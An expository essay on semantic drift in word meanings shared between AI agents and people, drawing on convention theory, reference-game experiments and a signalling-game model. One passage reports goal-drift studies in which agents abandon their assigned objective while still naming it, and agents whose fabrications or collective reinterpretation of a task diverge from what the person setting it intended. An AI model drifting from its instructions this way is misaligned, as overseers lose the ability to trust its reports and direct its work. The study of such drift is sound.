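# Semantic drift in vocabularies shared by agents and people

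## What a shared vocabulary is and when its meaning has drifted

A vocabulary is shared when the people and programs that use it apply its words similarly enough for one to act on what another has written. Semantic drift is a change over time in how a person, an AI system or an organisation applies a word that others still treat as shared. The change is easy to miss because the spelling stays the same. Linguists use the term for changes of meaning across whole languages and centuries, but drift also happens within one office over a few months. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps, writing to people and to one another as they go) now do some office work in ordinary words.

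### Six payments in January and June

In this invented case, a compliance officer at a payments firm works with two AI agents. Agent A screens payments, and Agent B decides which ones to hold. In January, each of the three labels six payments as "high-risk" or not. In June, each labels the same six again, treating every payment as if it had arrived that day.

| Payment | Officer, Jan → June | Agent A, Jan → June | Agent B, Jan → June |
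|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $48,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed that morning | yes → no | yes → yes | yes → yes |
| 2. $300 to the firm's usual stationer | no → no | no → no | no → no |
| 3. $9,000 to a bank in a country that comes under sanctions in April | no → yes | no → yes | no → yes |
| 4. $2,000 refund to an account in a stranger's name | yes → yes | yes → yes | no → no |
| 5. $15,000 to a long-standing supplier, sent at 3 a.m. | no → no | no → yes | no → no |
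| 6. $700 to a charity the firm has never paid before | no → no | no → yes | no → no |

In January the officer and Agent A both call a payment high-risk when there is a serious chance that the money will reach a thief or a party under sanctions. Agent B applies the same test but ignores sums under $5,000. This difference causes the disagreement over payment 4, which is as wide in January as in June. It is a standing mismatch rather than drift, because the meanings differed from the start. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a policy agent tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". The policy agent counts any concern and the execution agent counts only severe ones, but both assume they are enforcing the same policy.

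All three users change their label for payment 3 because a government has put the country under sanctions. They apply the same test in June as in January, but the situation has changed. The officer's new answer on payment 1 is a mistake. The officer skimmed past the note about the bank details and, on seeing it, retracts the answer under that same test.

Payments 5 and 6 are different because they show drift. Since an update in March, Agent A has called a payment high-risk whenever anything about it is unusual, such as the hour or a first-time payee. Pointing out the hour again would not make the agent retract the label, because the hour is now its reason for applying it.

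Counting changed labels would not have shown which user drifted, because every user changed at least one. Counting disagreements would not have worked either. The officer and Agent A agree on all six payments in January and disagree on three in June, but one of those three disagreements comes from the officer's mistake. In real cases, the reasons behind the labels are rarely visible, so the four explanations can be hard to tell apart.

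### The rule and what it picks out

Here, a word's meaning is the rule someone uses to apply it, and its extension is the set of cases the rule covers. Sanctions enlarged the extension of "high-risk" without changing the rule. Agent A's update changed the rule, which changed the extension as a result.

The rule for applying a word can be unwritten, and it can leave some cases unclear. According to the linguist Elizabeth Closs Traugott, in *Semantic change*, a basic claim of cognitive linguistics is that words have no fixed meanings and are instead cues from which people build a meaning in context, with a core and a periphery. This claim counts against the idea of a definition stored in the head, but it is compatible with the weaker idea needed here, a settled disposition to apply a word to some cases and not to others.

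Schoenegger and colleagues build their definition from such dispositions alone. Within a stated set of cases, the "stimulus meaning" of a term for an agent consists of the cases that prompt assent and those that prompt dissent, with the rest neutral. An outsider can check this meaning, but two different rules count as the same meaning whenever they give the same answers on the chosen cases, and a change in the world can be mistaken for a change in meaning. To explain why two agents might agree on a term today and contradict each other later, they cite changes in the agents and changes in the context together.

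So a claim of drift needs to specify a period, a set of users and a range of cases. Chamorro, the language of Guam, shows why the cases matter. According to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Semantic change*, the word *lågu* seems originally to have meant "seaward". In the main town, Hagåtña, the sea lies to the north, and after contact with Europeans, who used compass points, speakers there came to use *lågu* for "north". No request for directions within Hagåtña could have revealed the change, because both meanings gave the same direction. It became apparent when people from the town moved to places such as Malesso', where the sea lies to the southwest. Similarly, if the firm had tested its agents only on payments 1 to 4, Agent A's new rule would have given the same results as its old one.

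Whether drift is visible also depends on which users are compared. Suppose the officer and Agent B had changed their use in the same way as Agent A, in the same months. In June the three would agree, and comparing them would reveal no drift, although all of them would have drifted from their January use (and from any customer still going by the January leaflet). Linguists usually don't count a new use as a change until more than one person has adopted it. Traugott separates innovation, which speakers and hearers do constantly and mostly by accident, from change, which requires evidence that others have picked the innovation up. Even then, the old and new uses coexist. For example, "epic" has meant "impressive" to younger Americans since the 1980s, and it still describes long poems. By Traugott's standard, Agent A has innovated but "high-risk" has not yet changed. Even so, one agent's private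 rule is a problem for a firm that uses the label to decide which payments to hold.

### Why meanings hold, and what holds them

The standard account of what keeps a word's meaning stable comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969). It starts from the coordination problem, in which several people each want to do whatever fits with what the others do, and more than one combination would work. Lewis gives an example from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties called back, they blocked each other, and if both waited, the call did not resume. Residents fell into the habit of having the original caller call back, though having the other person do it would have worked nearly as well.

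Words pose the same problem. Suppose the officer and Agent A each score 1 if they attach the same rule to "high-risk" and 0 if they attach different ones. They each score 1 if both use it to mean "probably fraud", and also if both use it to mean "anything unusual". If either then switches alone, both drop to 0. Lewis's first, rough definition generalises this. A regularity of behaviour in a group is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. His fuller version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, adds that these facts are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on) and that there is a rival regularity people would have preferred to follow if the others had followed it.

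The clause about a rival makes word meanings arbitrary, since nothing about fraud requires the sound "high-risk". The clauses about expectation make them stable, because each time people conform they have more reason to expect conformity, and that expectation gives them a reason to conform again. Lewis calls the result a "metastable self-perpetuating system". It needs no founding agreement, which solves the puzzle Bertrand Russell raised when he pointed out that we can hardly imagine a parliament of speechless elders agreeing to call a cow a cow. On Lewis's account, they need only have happened on a usage, noticed that it worked, and kept using it.

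The same account implies that a meaning rests only on people's expectations of one another. It does not depend on penalties or on loyalty to past usage. Lewis grants that the highway patrol punishes Americans who drive on the left, but argues that if everyone else drove on the left, any sensible driver would do the same, even if the patrol still punished it. He also says that a Welsh speaker who slept for twenty years while the neighbours took up another language would hurry to learn the new one. People conform to what others do now, so if a whole group's usage shifts gradually, its members' expectations can shift with it without anyone noticing.

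In a 1975 paper, Lewis applied this directly to language, after loosening his definition so that beliefs as well as actions could be conventional. A group uses a language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language: speakers try to say only what is true in it, and hearers believe what they are told. In the invented firm, drift leaves speaker and hearer following different rules. In June, Agent A is truthful by its new rule, but Agent B trusts it by the old one and so holds a charity's $700.

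Lewis also saw that past agreement never settles the next case by itself. Yesterday I telephoned you, the line failed, and I rang back. Today you telephone me and the line fails. By yesterday's precedent, I should ring back if the rule is that I do it, but you should if the rule is that the caller does. Lewis writes that innumerable analogies fit any precedent, and that people coordinate only because they mostly notice the same ones. The economist Robert Sugden, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, calls this a coordination problem in its own right, because each side must extend the past in the same way as the other. Two users can therefore agree on every payment they have seen and still disagree about a new one, even though neither has drifted. The new payment is the first to expose a standing mismatch between them.

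Critics have attacked nearly every clause of the definition, and two of the objections bear on vocabularies that people share with machines. Tyler Burge denies that the parties must know of any alternative, and attributes the stability of conventions partly to inertia, superstition and ignorance. Ruth Millikan goes further and requires only that people reproduce a pattern because there is a precedent for it. Her version is easier to apply to AI agents, because language models uncontroversially reproduce precedent, while it is contentious whether they expect anything of other people's expectations. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls Lewis's theory still arguably the received view, but argues that one individual can hold a convention as a way of coordinating with past and future selves. On that view, even with no second user involved, Agent A's June reading of its January notes can differ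 from what it meant when it wrote them.

If expectation alone holds a convention up, then changing enough expectations should bring it down. Experimenters test this with the naming game, in which players meet in pairs and score by choosing the same name for something. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which ran the game with language models as players, reports that controlled experiments with people support a tipping point when about 25% of the group commits to a new choice, while estimates from life outside the laboratory run from 0.3% to 40%. Small committed minorities of models overturned conventions as well, according to the researchers' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). These games concern which name wins, not how far a name reaches, so they support the general mechanism more than any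 particular forecast about drift. (A related family of models, signalling games with agents that learn, adds the pressure of reward.)

Expectations also depend on memory. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook, a forum whose members are all AI agents, with Reddit and with PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. New words caught on readily at Moltbook. "Crustafarian", for followers of a religion that agents founded there, spread to more than 80 sub-communities. But the words that appeared around a given word, which the researchers used to estimate its meaning, changed about twice as much from one period to the next as on either human forum. The researchers note that human usage also drifts, but within limits set by earlier usage. They suggest that the models behind the agents learn nothing from the forum, so past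 usage doesn't accumulate and constrain later usage, an explanation that fits Lewis's account well. The evidence is indirect, though, because a word's neighbours also change when a forum takes up new subjects, and Agent A's kind of drift concerns the cases to which a word applies.

### The main kinds of historical change

Historical linguists classify changes of meaning by how a word's new extension relates to its old one. In broadening, the new extension contains the old. English "arrive" once meant reaching land after a long voyage, and now covers reaching any destination by any transport. Narrowing is the reverse, as when Old English *dēor*, a word for animals of many kinds, came to mean only deer. eCampusOntario gives these examples and three more in which a word comes to refer to something outside its old extension. "Bead" meant a prayer, then came to mean something associated with prayer,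 the little balls on a string that people used to count their prayers. The name of a part can also be used for the whole, as in the slang "wheels" for a car, and the name of a whole can be used for a part, as when "Canada" signs a trade deal but only its government has done so.

One word can go through several of these changes. Traugott traces "toilet" in small steps from a piece of cloth to a cloth for a dressing table, then to the table, to the washing that people did at it, and finally to the bathroom fixture. Agent A's "high-risk" broadened. If the agent had begun to apply the word to customers who send such payments, its meaning would have shifted to something associated with the payments.

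### Other things that go by the name of drift

Several neighbouring subjects also use the word "drift". *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) defines semantic drift as generated text leaving the subject set by the prompt, with a growing loss of relevance, coherence or truth. In its experiments, LLaMA 2, a model now several generations old, wrote short biographies in which correct facts tended to come first and false ones later. Text can drift in this sense even if every word keeps its ordinary meaning.

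Goal drift, the subject of *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), is an agent's departure over time from the objective in its instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, then pressed them to favour low-emission companies. Most newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps, but several drifted from it after taking over from a weaker model that had already done so. Some of these still named the right goal while failing to pursue it, so they drifted without changing what they meant by "profit". Goal drift and semantic drift can also occur together. An agent that came to count reduced emissions as "profit" would depart from its goal because the word's meaning had changed.

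Engineers call a change in the mix of cases reaching a system "data drift". If the firm's foreign payments doubled by June, more payments would get the label under the same rule. Engineers use "concept drift" for a change in the right answer to a given input, and the term can cover payment 3 as well as payments 5 and 6.

Writing on groups of AI agents uses the term "semantic drift" most loosely. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) measures "individual semantic drift" on Moltbook by comparing the first half of an agent's posts with the second half, so an agent that only changed topics from poetry to finance would count as drifting. The blog post *Semantic Drift Between Agents* describes one agent that uses "policy" to mean its system prompt and another that uses it to mean an operator's decision. This is a mismatch, but it is drift only if one of them used to mean something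 else. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) counts it as drift when agents use different names for the same machine, such as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" and "North Machining Area".

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "shared-understanding drift", in which agents adapt to one another until their common vocabulary and conventions no longer match the facts, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has. This covers two processes. In one, an agent's fabrication enters the shared record and the other agents treat it as real, which spreads a false belief but need not change the meaning of any word. In the other, the agents together come to interpret a task differently from how the person who set it meant it. This second process is semantic drift in the full sense, and the agents' agreement with one another would hide it.

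## How conversation partners settle on local meanings

People, like agents, can come to share a meaning that nobody outside their group would recognise. Two people can do this within minutes, and it usually helps them. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, give the example of Alan, who says "my dogs" to Barbara and means his feet. The phrase works if she knows what he means and both know that she does. Psychologists use the term common ground for what people in a conversation know and know that they share.

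### From a long description to a short label

Researchers study this process with reference games, in which one player has to get another to pick out an object that has no ready name. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), *Referring as a collaborative process*, two students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with a set of the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put a shuffled set in the same order using only their conversation.

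Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs divide every reference into two parts. The director presents a phrase, and the matcher accepts it, either by saying so or by letting the conversation move on. If the matcher does not accept it, the two correct, expand or replace the phrase until both accept it. In one recorded exchange, a visitor plans to stay "til uh Monday", and the listener checks that this means a week from tomorrow before going on. Once both have accepted a phrase, it joins their common ground, and the director can say less next time. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that partners try to minimise their joint effort, so a director may offer a rough phrase and leave the matcher to help finish it. Partners can also wrongly believe they agree, because, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out, a listener may let the conversation continue without noticing a misunderstanding.

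Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, studied this shortening in 83 pairs. In an online chat, a director described the same 12 tangrams six times to a matcher, who tried to pick them out. In the first round, 75% of matchers sent at least one message, often a question, compared with 4% in the last. Directors shortened a description more after the matcher had chosen correctly than after a mistake. They tended to drop whole phrases, and nouns were the words most likely to remain. In an older experiment the researchers cite, an "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "martini".

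Words that a director initially used for only one of the 12 figures were more likely to last than words used for several. The most distinctive word in the first description was still in use in the last round at least 24% of the time, compared with less than 7% for a word picked at random.

In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to see an object and what to call it. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) recounts one of their experiments, in which speakers who had been calling an object "the shoe" switched to "the pennyloafer" when other shoes appeared beside it. Many still said "the pennyloafer" after the other shoes had gone, when "the shoe" would again have been enough, which suggests that speakers don't choose names for brevity alone.

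Pacts are also specific to the partners who made them. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) replaced the matcher with a newcomer after six rounds, directors went back to longer descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. The directors evidently did not expect a newcomer to understand the old labels.

### Why success drives pairs apart

*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that word choice varies a great deal between conversations but very little within one. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman tracked how this pattern develops by converting each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Over the six rounds, each pair's descriptions of a figure stabilized, while different pairs' descriptions of the same figure became less alike.

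Hawkins and colleagues explain the divergence with a computer model. In its simplest version, two simulated players have two objects, a circle and a square, and two words that mean nothing yet. The speaker has to refer to the circle and picks a word at random. If the listener chooses the circle, both players become more confident that this word means "circle". They also infer that the other word probably means "square", since a cooperative speaker would otherwise have had no reason to avoid it. They repeat the choice in the next round, which strengthens it. In another pair, the speaker may pick the other word, and success then strengthens the opposite vocabulary. Both pairs soon communicate almost perfectly, but neither can tell that the other uses the words differently, because each gets feedback only from its own exchanges.

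A version with longer messages explains why descriptions start long. Suppose the speaker wants the listener to choose the square, and thinks each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning "square" to the listener and a 45% chance of meaning "circle". One word would mislead the listener 45% of the time. Two words mislead only if both mean "circle", which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. About half the time the words contradict each other and the listener has to guess. The speaker therefore has good reason to use both words. Now suppose that several successes have raised the speaker's confidence in each word to 95%. One word misleads 5% of the time and two words 0.25%, so the second word adds little, and the speaker drops it. Which word the speaker keeps again depends partly on luck.

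Most reference games, like the naming game, show only which label players settle on. Another experiment by Hawkins and colleagues comes closer to showing which objects a word covers. Pairs of players had 16 invented words and eight objects that differed in shape, in colour or texture, and in finer shading. Some pairs constantly had to tell near-identical objects apart, while others needed only coarser distinctions. After 96 rounds, the researchers asked players to mark every object each word could apply to. The meanings reflected the distinctions each pair had needed. In the matching simulation, 79% of words came to name a single object when the task required fine distinctions, compared with 9% when it did not.

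The same could happen to "high-risk" in the invented payments firm. An officer and an agent who handle only refunds might come to use it for any refund to a new account, because they have no other use for the label. A second pair, who handle foreign transfers, might keep it for possible breaches of sanctions. Each pair would work together smoothly. Trouble would start, and the private pacts would become semantic drift, when a file moved between desks or was read by a manager who still used the original meaning.

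### How a pact spreads to a community

A pact can also grow into a community-wide convention. Hawkins and colleagues propose that people hold expectations about each partner, which rest on a more general expectation about what anyone in the community is likely to understand. One partner's use of a label changes the general expectation only slightly, since it may be that person's quirk, but if several partners use it, people can infer that a stranger probably will too. If people kept a separate vocabulary for each partner, such conventions would be hard to explain, because they would start from nothing with every stranger. A single vocabulary for everybody would give them no reason to lengthen their descriptions for a newcomer, as the directors in the 1992 experiment did.

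To test this, the researchers put 92 people into 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three members in turn, describing the same four tangrams. Descriptions became shorter while a pair played together and longer again when a new partner arrived, but the opening description was shorter with each new partner. Of the three accounts, only the mixed one predicts all these changes in length. Labels also became more alike between members who were not currently playing together.

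Practice at describing tangrams might explain some of the result. The researchers reply that general skill would not lead different groups to settle on different labels, as these groups did, though they grant that further experiments could better separate the two explanations. The groups were also tiny, and every member met every other. Within those limits, groups show the same pattern as pairs, with members converging on shared labels that differ from those of other groups.

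### People and GPT-5 in the same game

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, asked whether language models do the same. The paper's "conventions" are what this account calls pacts. The players were people and GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Each pair saw a grid of 10 tangrams and played 50 rounds, in five blocks that each covered every figure once. After each round, both partners learned which figure the director had meant and which one the matcher had chosen, and they swapped roles. The 109 people whose data the researchers kept did not know whether their partner was human.

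Besides accuracy and length, the researchers measured word overlap between a pair's descriptions of the same figure in consecutive blocks. They divided the number of distinct words that appeared in both descriptions by the total number of distinct words across the two.

| Pair | Correct choices, first → last block | Words per description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
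| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 | highest throughout, about twice the human pairs' by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% → 70% | between the other two, about 30 at the end | 0.23 → 0.30 |

The AI pairs improved fastest, reaching 86% in the second block, but barely shortened their messages. Analogies such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of human pairs' descriptions but only 5% of AI pairs'. GPT-5 tended to list shapes and angles, or to combine these with analogies. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. When GPT-5 directed a human matcher, it was no more likely to keep wording that had worked than wording that had failed. Every other combination of partners kept successful wording more often than failed wording.

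To test whether the mixed pairs failed only because GPT-5 wrote in an unfamiliar style, the researchers ran a second experiment with a "humanlike" prompt that told it to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. The prompt removed the difference in length between mixed and human pairs, brought the mix of analogies and geometry close to the human one, and led GPT-5 to keep successful wording more often than unsuccessful wording. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed far below that of human pairs. Overlap did not rise significantly and also remained lower. People took this version of GPT-5 for a human 59% of the time, so some of them failed to reach an understanding with a partner they believed to be a person.

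Jones and colleagues conclude that to form a pact, partners must see the figures in a similar way as well as be able to repeat each other's words. Two copies of GPT-5 would see the figures similarly from the start because they share their training. The second experiment is evidence that style is not the whole explanation. The researchers infer from the remaining gap that people and models see the figures differently, but they did not measure this directly.

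### The same overlap without a shared history

Two speakers who describe the same figure will use some of the same words even if they have never met, so repeated wording can arise without a pact. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs from the KTH Tangrams corpus, a collection of recorded games. The board held 20 pieces in various shapes, colours and sizes. The score rose by one point for a correct guess and fell by two for a wrong one.

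The researchers then built artificial pairs. They matched a round from one pair with a round in which another pair described the same target at about the same stage of the game. Where possible, they also matched the number of turns and whether the guess succeeded. Both speakers in an artificial pair had experience of the task, but not with each other. If a shared history causes the overlap, the artificial pairs should have less overlap than the real ones.

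In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used, but such turns were rare in artificial pairs, whose members had no history together. Among agents, the average share of such turns was almost the same in real pairs (97.9%) and artificial ones (98.2%). When describing a figure for the second time, people cut their descriptions from about 29 words to 15 (47%), while agents cut theirs from about 72 to 69 (less than 4%). Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents succeeded without forming pacts, by writing exhaustive descriptions in a vocabulary they already had.

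### What each study can establish

Both studies used GPT-5 and tangrams, but Jones and colleagues interpret the AI pairs' wording as developed together, while Wang and colleagues interpret it as wording the models already had. The studies' designs differ in ways that matter for deciding between these interpretations.

| | Jones and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning setting | low | high |
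| Figures on the board | 10, all resembling people | 20, in various colours and sizes |
| Times an AI pair described each figure | 5 | 1.7 on average |
| AI pairs' success | 56%, rising to 99% | 95% overall, falling later in the session |
| What counts as overlap | the proportion of words repeated from the pair's last description | whether a turn contains at least one shared expression |
| Comparison with partners who share no history | none | artificial pairs |

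The best evidence for pacts is the rise from 56% to 99%. If the two copies of GPT-5 had started with a suitable vocabulary, it should have worked in the first block, so something in the earlier rounds evidently helped. That may not have been specific to the partner. Both copies received the right answer after every round, so each might have learned how GPT-5 generally describes these figures and done just as well with a copy from another game. Jones and colleagues had no comparison that could distinguish these possibilities.

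Wang and colleagues compared real pairs of agents with a baseline, but their measure checked only whether a pair shared any wording, so it could miss a real difference. An agent's turn averaged about 59 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 7 for a person's, and a turn that long will almost always contain some shared expression. Both kinds of pair scored about 98%. When the researchers instead counted how much wording the agents shared, real pairs came out modestly ahead in the middle rounds. The agents also had little history to draw on, because a session ended as soon as one of them revealed the tag that identified a piece, and most pieces came up only once or twice.

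The first study shows that AI pairs benefit from earlier rounds, but not that the benefit depends on the partner. In the second, high word overlap alone is not evidence of a pact, though agents might still form one in a longer game. Neither study replaced an agent's partner midway, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did with people. If accuracy fell when a copy from another game replaced the partner, that would be good evidence of a pact.

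If copies of one model rely on a common vocabulary, separate pairs should use terms in fairly similar ways, and the serious mismatches will be with people and other models. If the copies form pacts instead, separate pairs could drift apart as human pairs do, even though every agent runs on the same model.

In a small test, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, paired GPT-5.2 with two other companies' models in a game about pictures of baskets. First-round accuracy was between 25% and 33% with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 92% for two copies of GPT-5.2. This fits the idea that copies of the same model start with an advantage. But pairs with Gemini 3 Pro started at 83% to 92%, and the researchers ran each combination at most twice.

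### When models do shorten their labels

The main experiment by Zeng, Li and colleagues tested all four combinations of human and AI directors and matchers. Each pair matched 12 baskets in four rounds and kept the same roles throughout. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%, and they used as many words at the end as at the beginning. Pairs with an AI director and a human matcher started at 85% and then lost about 15 percentage points a round. The AI director kept adding new words to its descriptions and sometimes took the baskets in the wrong order. Some human matchers asked it to clarify, then seemed to give up.

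These falling scores for AI pairs seem to contradict the rising ones in the tangram game. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), researchers from both teams investigated why. They ran 40 sessions of the basket game with pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 agents, using two kinds of prompt. In one, they told the agents to be informative but concise. In the other, they explicitly told the director to shorten its descriptions from round to round.

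Under the general advice, both models remained wordy, with GPT-5.2 averaging about 1,250 words a round and GPT-5.5 about 710. The direct instruction cut these averages by 63% and 76%, respectively. GPT-5.5 settled on labels such as "tall cylinder", repeated them exactly by the last round and still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 92.5%. Some labels had become too short to identify a single basket, such as "dark round basket" on a board with several candidates.

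Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the prompt explains why models shorten their labels in one study and not in another. They warn against treating the short labels as human-like pacts, because the agents were told to be brief and did not work out for themselves that their partner now needed less. The two prompts also differed in other ways, including the format of the answers, so the instruction to be brief may not account for the whole effect. The prompt also does not explain the falling accuracy, since both models stayed accurate with either prompt. It may have helped that this version of the game, unlike the original, kept pictures from earlier rounds available to the agents.

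Models can also learn to shorten labels without being told to. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Gemma 3, a smaller open model, on simulated games between a speaker and a listener. The speaker produced four descriptions of each picture, and the listener tried to identify the picture from each one. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest successful description over longer or failed ones. They used no examples of people forming pacts.

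Afterwards the model played with human listeners. Over repeated descriptions of the same photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and its success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The model had to be trained for both success and brevity. A model trained only for success wrote slightly longer messages as the game went on, and with one trained only for brevity, a simulated listener's accuracy was close to chance.

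This result with people is better than the one the "humanlike" prompt achieved, but the game was easier. The model had only four pictures to tell apart, and it was always the speaker, so the listeners could learn its labels and it never had to learn theirs. In the tangram game, GPT-5 also had to learn its partner's labels. Brennan noticed in 1996 that people who talk to computer systems often adopt the system's terms. If they still do, a person and an agent may come to share a vocabulary mainly because the person has adopted the agent's terms.

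## How training for reward changes what words do

A conceptual pact usually applies only between the partners who made it. Training can build a similar private agreement into the models. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries different responses, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. If two agents exchange messages and are rewarded only for completing a task, they can come to use ordinary words in ways an outsider would misunderstand.

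### Two codes with the same score

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) works through a very small signalling game, a model in which one agent sees something and sends a message, and another acts on the message. David Lewis used such games in his account of convention. In this paper's game, an instructor sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and writes either "push red" or "push blue". An executor, who cannot see the shape, reads the message and pushes a button. Both agents score 1 if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise.

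The agents can score 1 every time whether they use the messages in their English sense or swap their meanings. In the swapped code, the instructor writes "push blue" for a triangle and the executor responds by pushing red. Both codes earn the same score because it depends on the shape and the button, not on the message. The difference would matter only if a person, or an agent from another pair, gave the executor an instruction.

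Which code the agents learn depends on where they start. In the model, a single number describes each agent. The instructor's number, θI, is the probability that it names the correct button. The executor's number, θE, is the probability that it pushes the button named in the message. The pair succeeds if both agents follow English or if both reverse it, so the expected reward is

J = θI θE + (1 − θI)(1 − θE).

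Training nudges each number in whichever direction raises J. The slope of J is 2(θE − 1/2) with respect to θI, and 2(θI − 1/2) with respect to θE. The factor of 2 affects only how fast the agents learn, so it can go:

- θI changes at the rate θE − 1/2
- θE changes at the rate θI − 1/2

Each agent adapts to the other. If the instructor names the wrong button more than half the time, the executor will score better by doing the opposite of what the message says.

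Adding the two rates shows that θI + θE − 1 grows in proportion to its own size, as e^t, where t is training time. Subtracting them shows that the gap θE − θI shrinks as e^(−t). The agents become more alike, and their sum moves further from 1 in whichever direction it started. If the sum starts above 1, both numbers rise to 1 and the English meanings win. If it starts below 1, both fall to 0 and the meanings end up reversed. (If it starts at exactly 1, both settle at 1/2 and the messages carry no information.)

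Suppose that θI starts at 0.3 and θE at 0.6. The executor begins on the right side of 1/2, but the sum is only 0.9. Solving the two equations gives

θE = 1/2 + 0.15e^(−t) − 0.05e^t.

This equals 1/2 when e^(2t) = 3, which happens at t = (ln 3)/2, or about 0.55.

| Training time | Instructor, θI | Executor, θE | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
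| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| about 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

At first the instructor improves, because the executor is more often right than wrong. But the instructor starts 0.2 below 1/2 and the executor only 0.1 above it, so the executor moves away from English twice as fast as the instructor moves towards it. Once the executor falls below 1/2, the instructor starts moving away from English too. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only the reward would see steady progress.

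### Why a second task helps

Suppose that the same executor also works with a second instructor, on a task that rewards the opposite choices, blue for a triangle and red for a square. θI2 is still the probability that this instructor writes "push red" for a triangle or "push blue" for a square, which is now the wrong message. If both instructors start at 0.3, the first writes the wrong message for its task 70% of the time, while the second writes the right one 70% of the time because its task is reversed.

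With the same constant factor removed, the rates become:

- θI1 changes at the rate θE − 1/2
- θI2 changes at the rate 1/2 − θE
- θE changes at the rate θI1 − θI2

At the start θI1 and θI2 are equal, so the first instructor's pull towards the reversed meanings cancels the second's pull towards the English ones, and the executor does not move. But θE is 0.6, so the executor still follows English more often than not, which makes θI1 rise and θI2 fall. Their difference becomes positive and pushes θE towards 1. Jacob and colleagues prove that if the instructors start out identical and θE starts above 1/2, the executor never drifts, however bad the instructors' starting point.

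The result depends on the two instructors starting out identical. By the same algebra, if the first instructor starts at 0.3 and the second at 0.5, an executor at 0.6 does drift, because the second instructor's messages are random and don't offset the pull of the first.

The model is also simple, with two shapes, two messages, two buttons, and tasks that are exact opposites. Because an agent has only one number to adjust, it cannot change its use of "push red" without changing "push blue" by the same amount. Jacob and colleagues point out that this assumes different messages should lead to different actions. They leave richer games to later work.

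### The same idea in a strategy game

Jacob and colleagues tested whether the result holds in a harder setting, MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and attack the opponent's base. The instructor chose from the 500 commands that people had used most often in recorded games, so it could not invent ungrammatical messages. The executor turned each command into actions for individual units. Both first learned to imitate people from about 76,000 pairs of instructions and actions, then trained together with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing or drawing.

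For the multitask version, the researchers changed how effective each type of unit was against the others. One executor played under three sets of rules, with a separate instructor for each. The researchers then paired the executors with unfamiliar instructors, reasoning that an executor with a private code would do badly with a new partner. One of these instructors had trained only by imitating people, and the others had trained under rules the executor had never played.

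| Unfamiliar instructor | Executor trained on one set of rules | One set of rules, three times as many games | Three sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people, original rules | 48.4% wins | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Trained on variant D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on variant E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Trained on variant F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

The multitask executor had the highest win rate every time, but it had also played three times as many games in total as the executor in the first column. It led that executor by 12 to 15 percentage points. It led the executor in the middle column, which had played the same total number of games as the multitask executor, by only 1.5 to 4 points. Much of the advantage may therefore come from practice, and the win rate cannot separate skill at the game from faithful reading of the commands.

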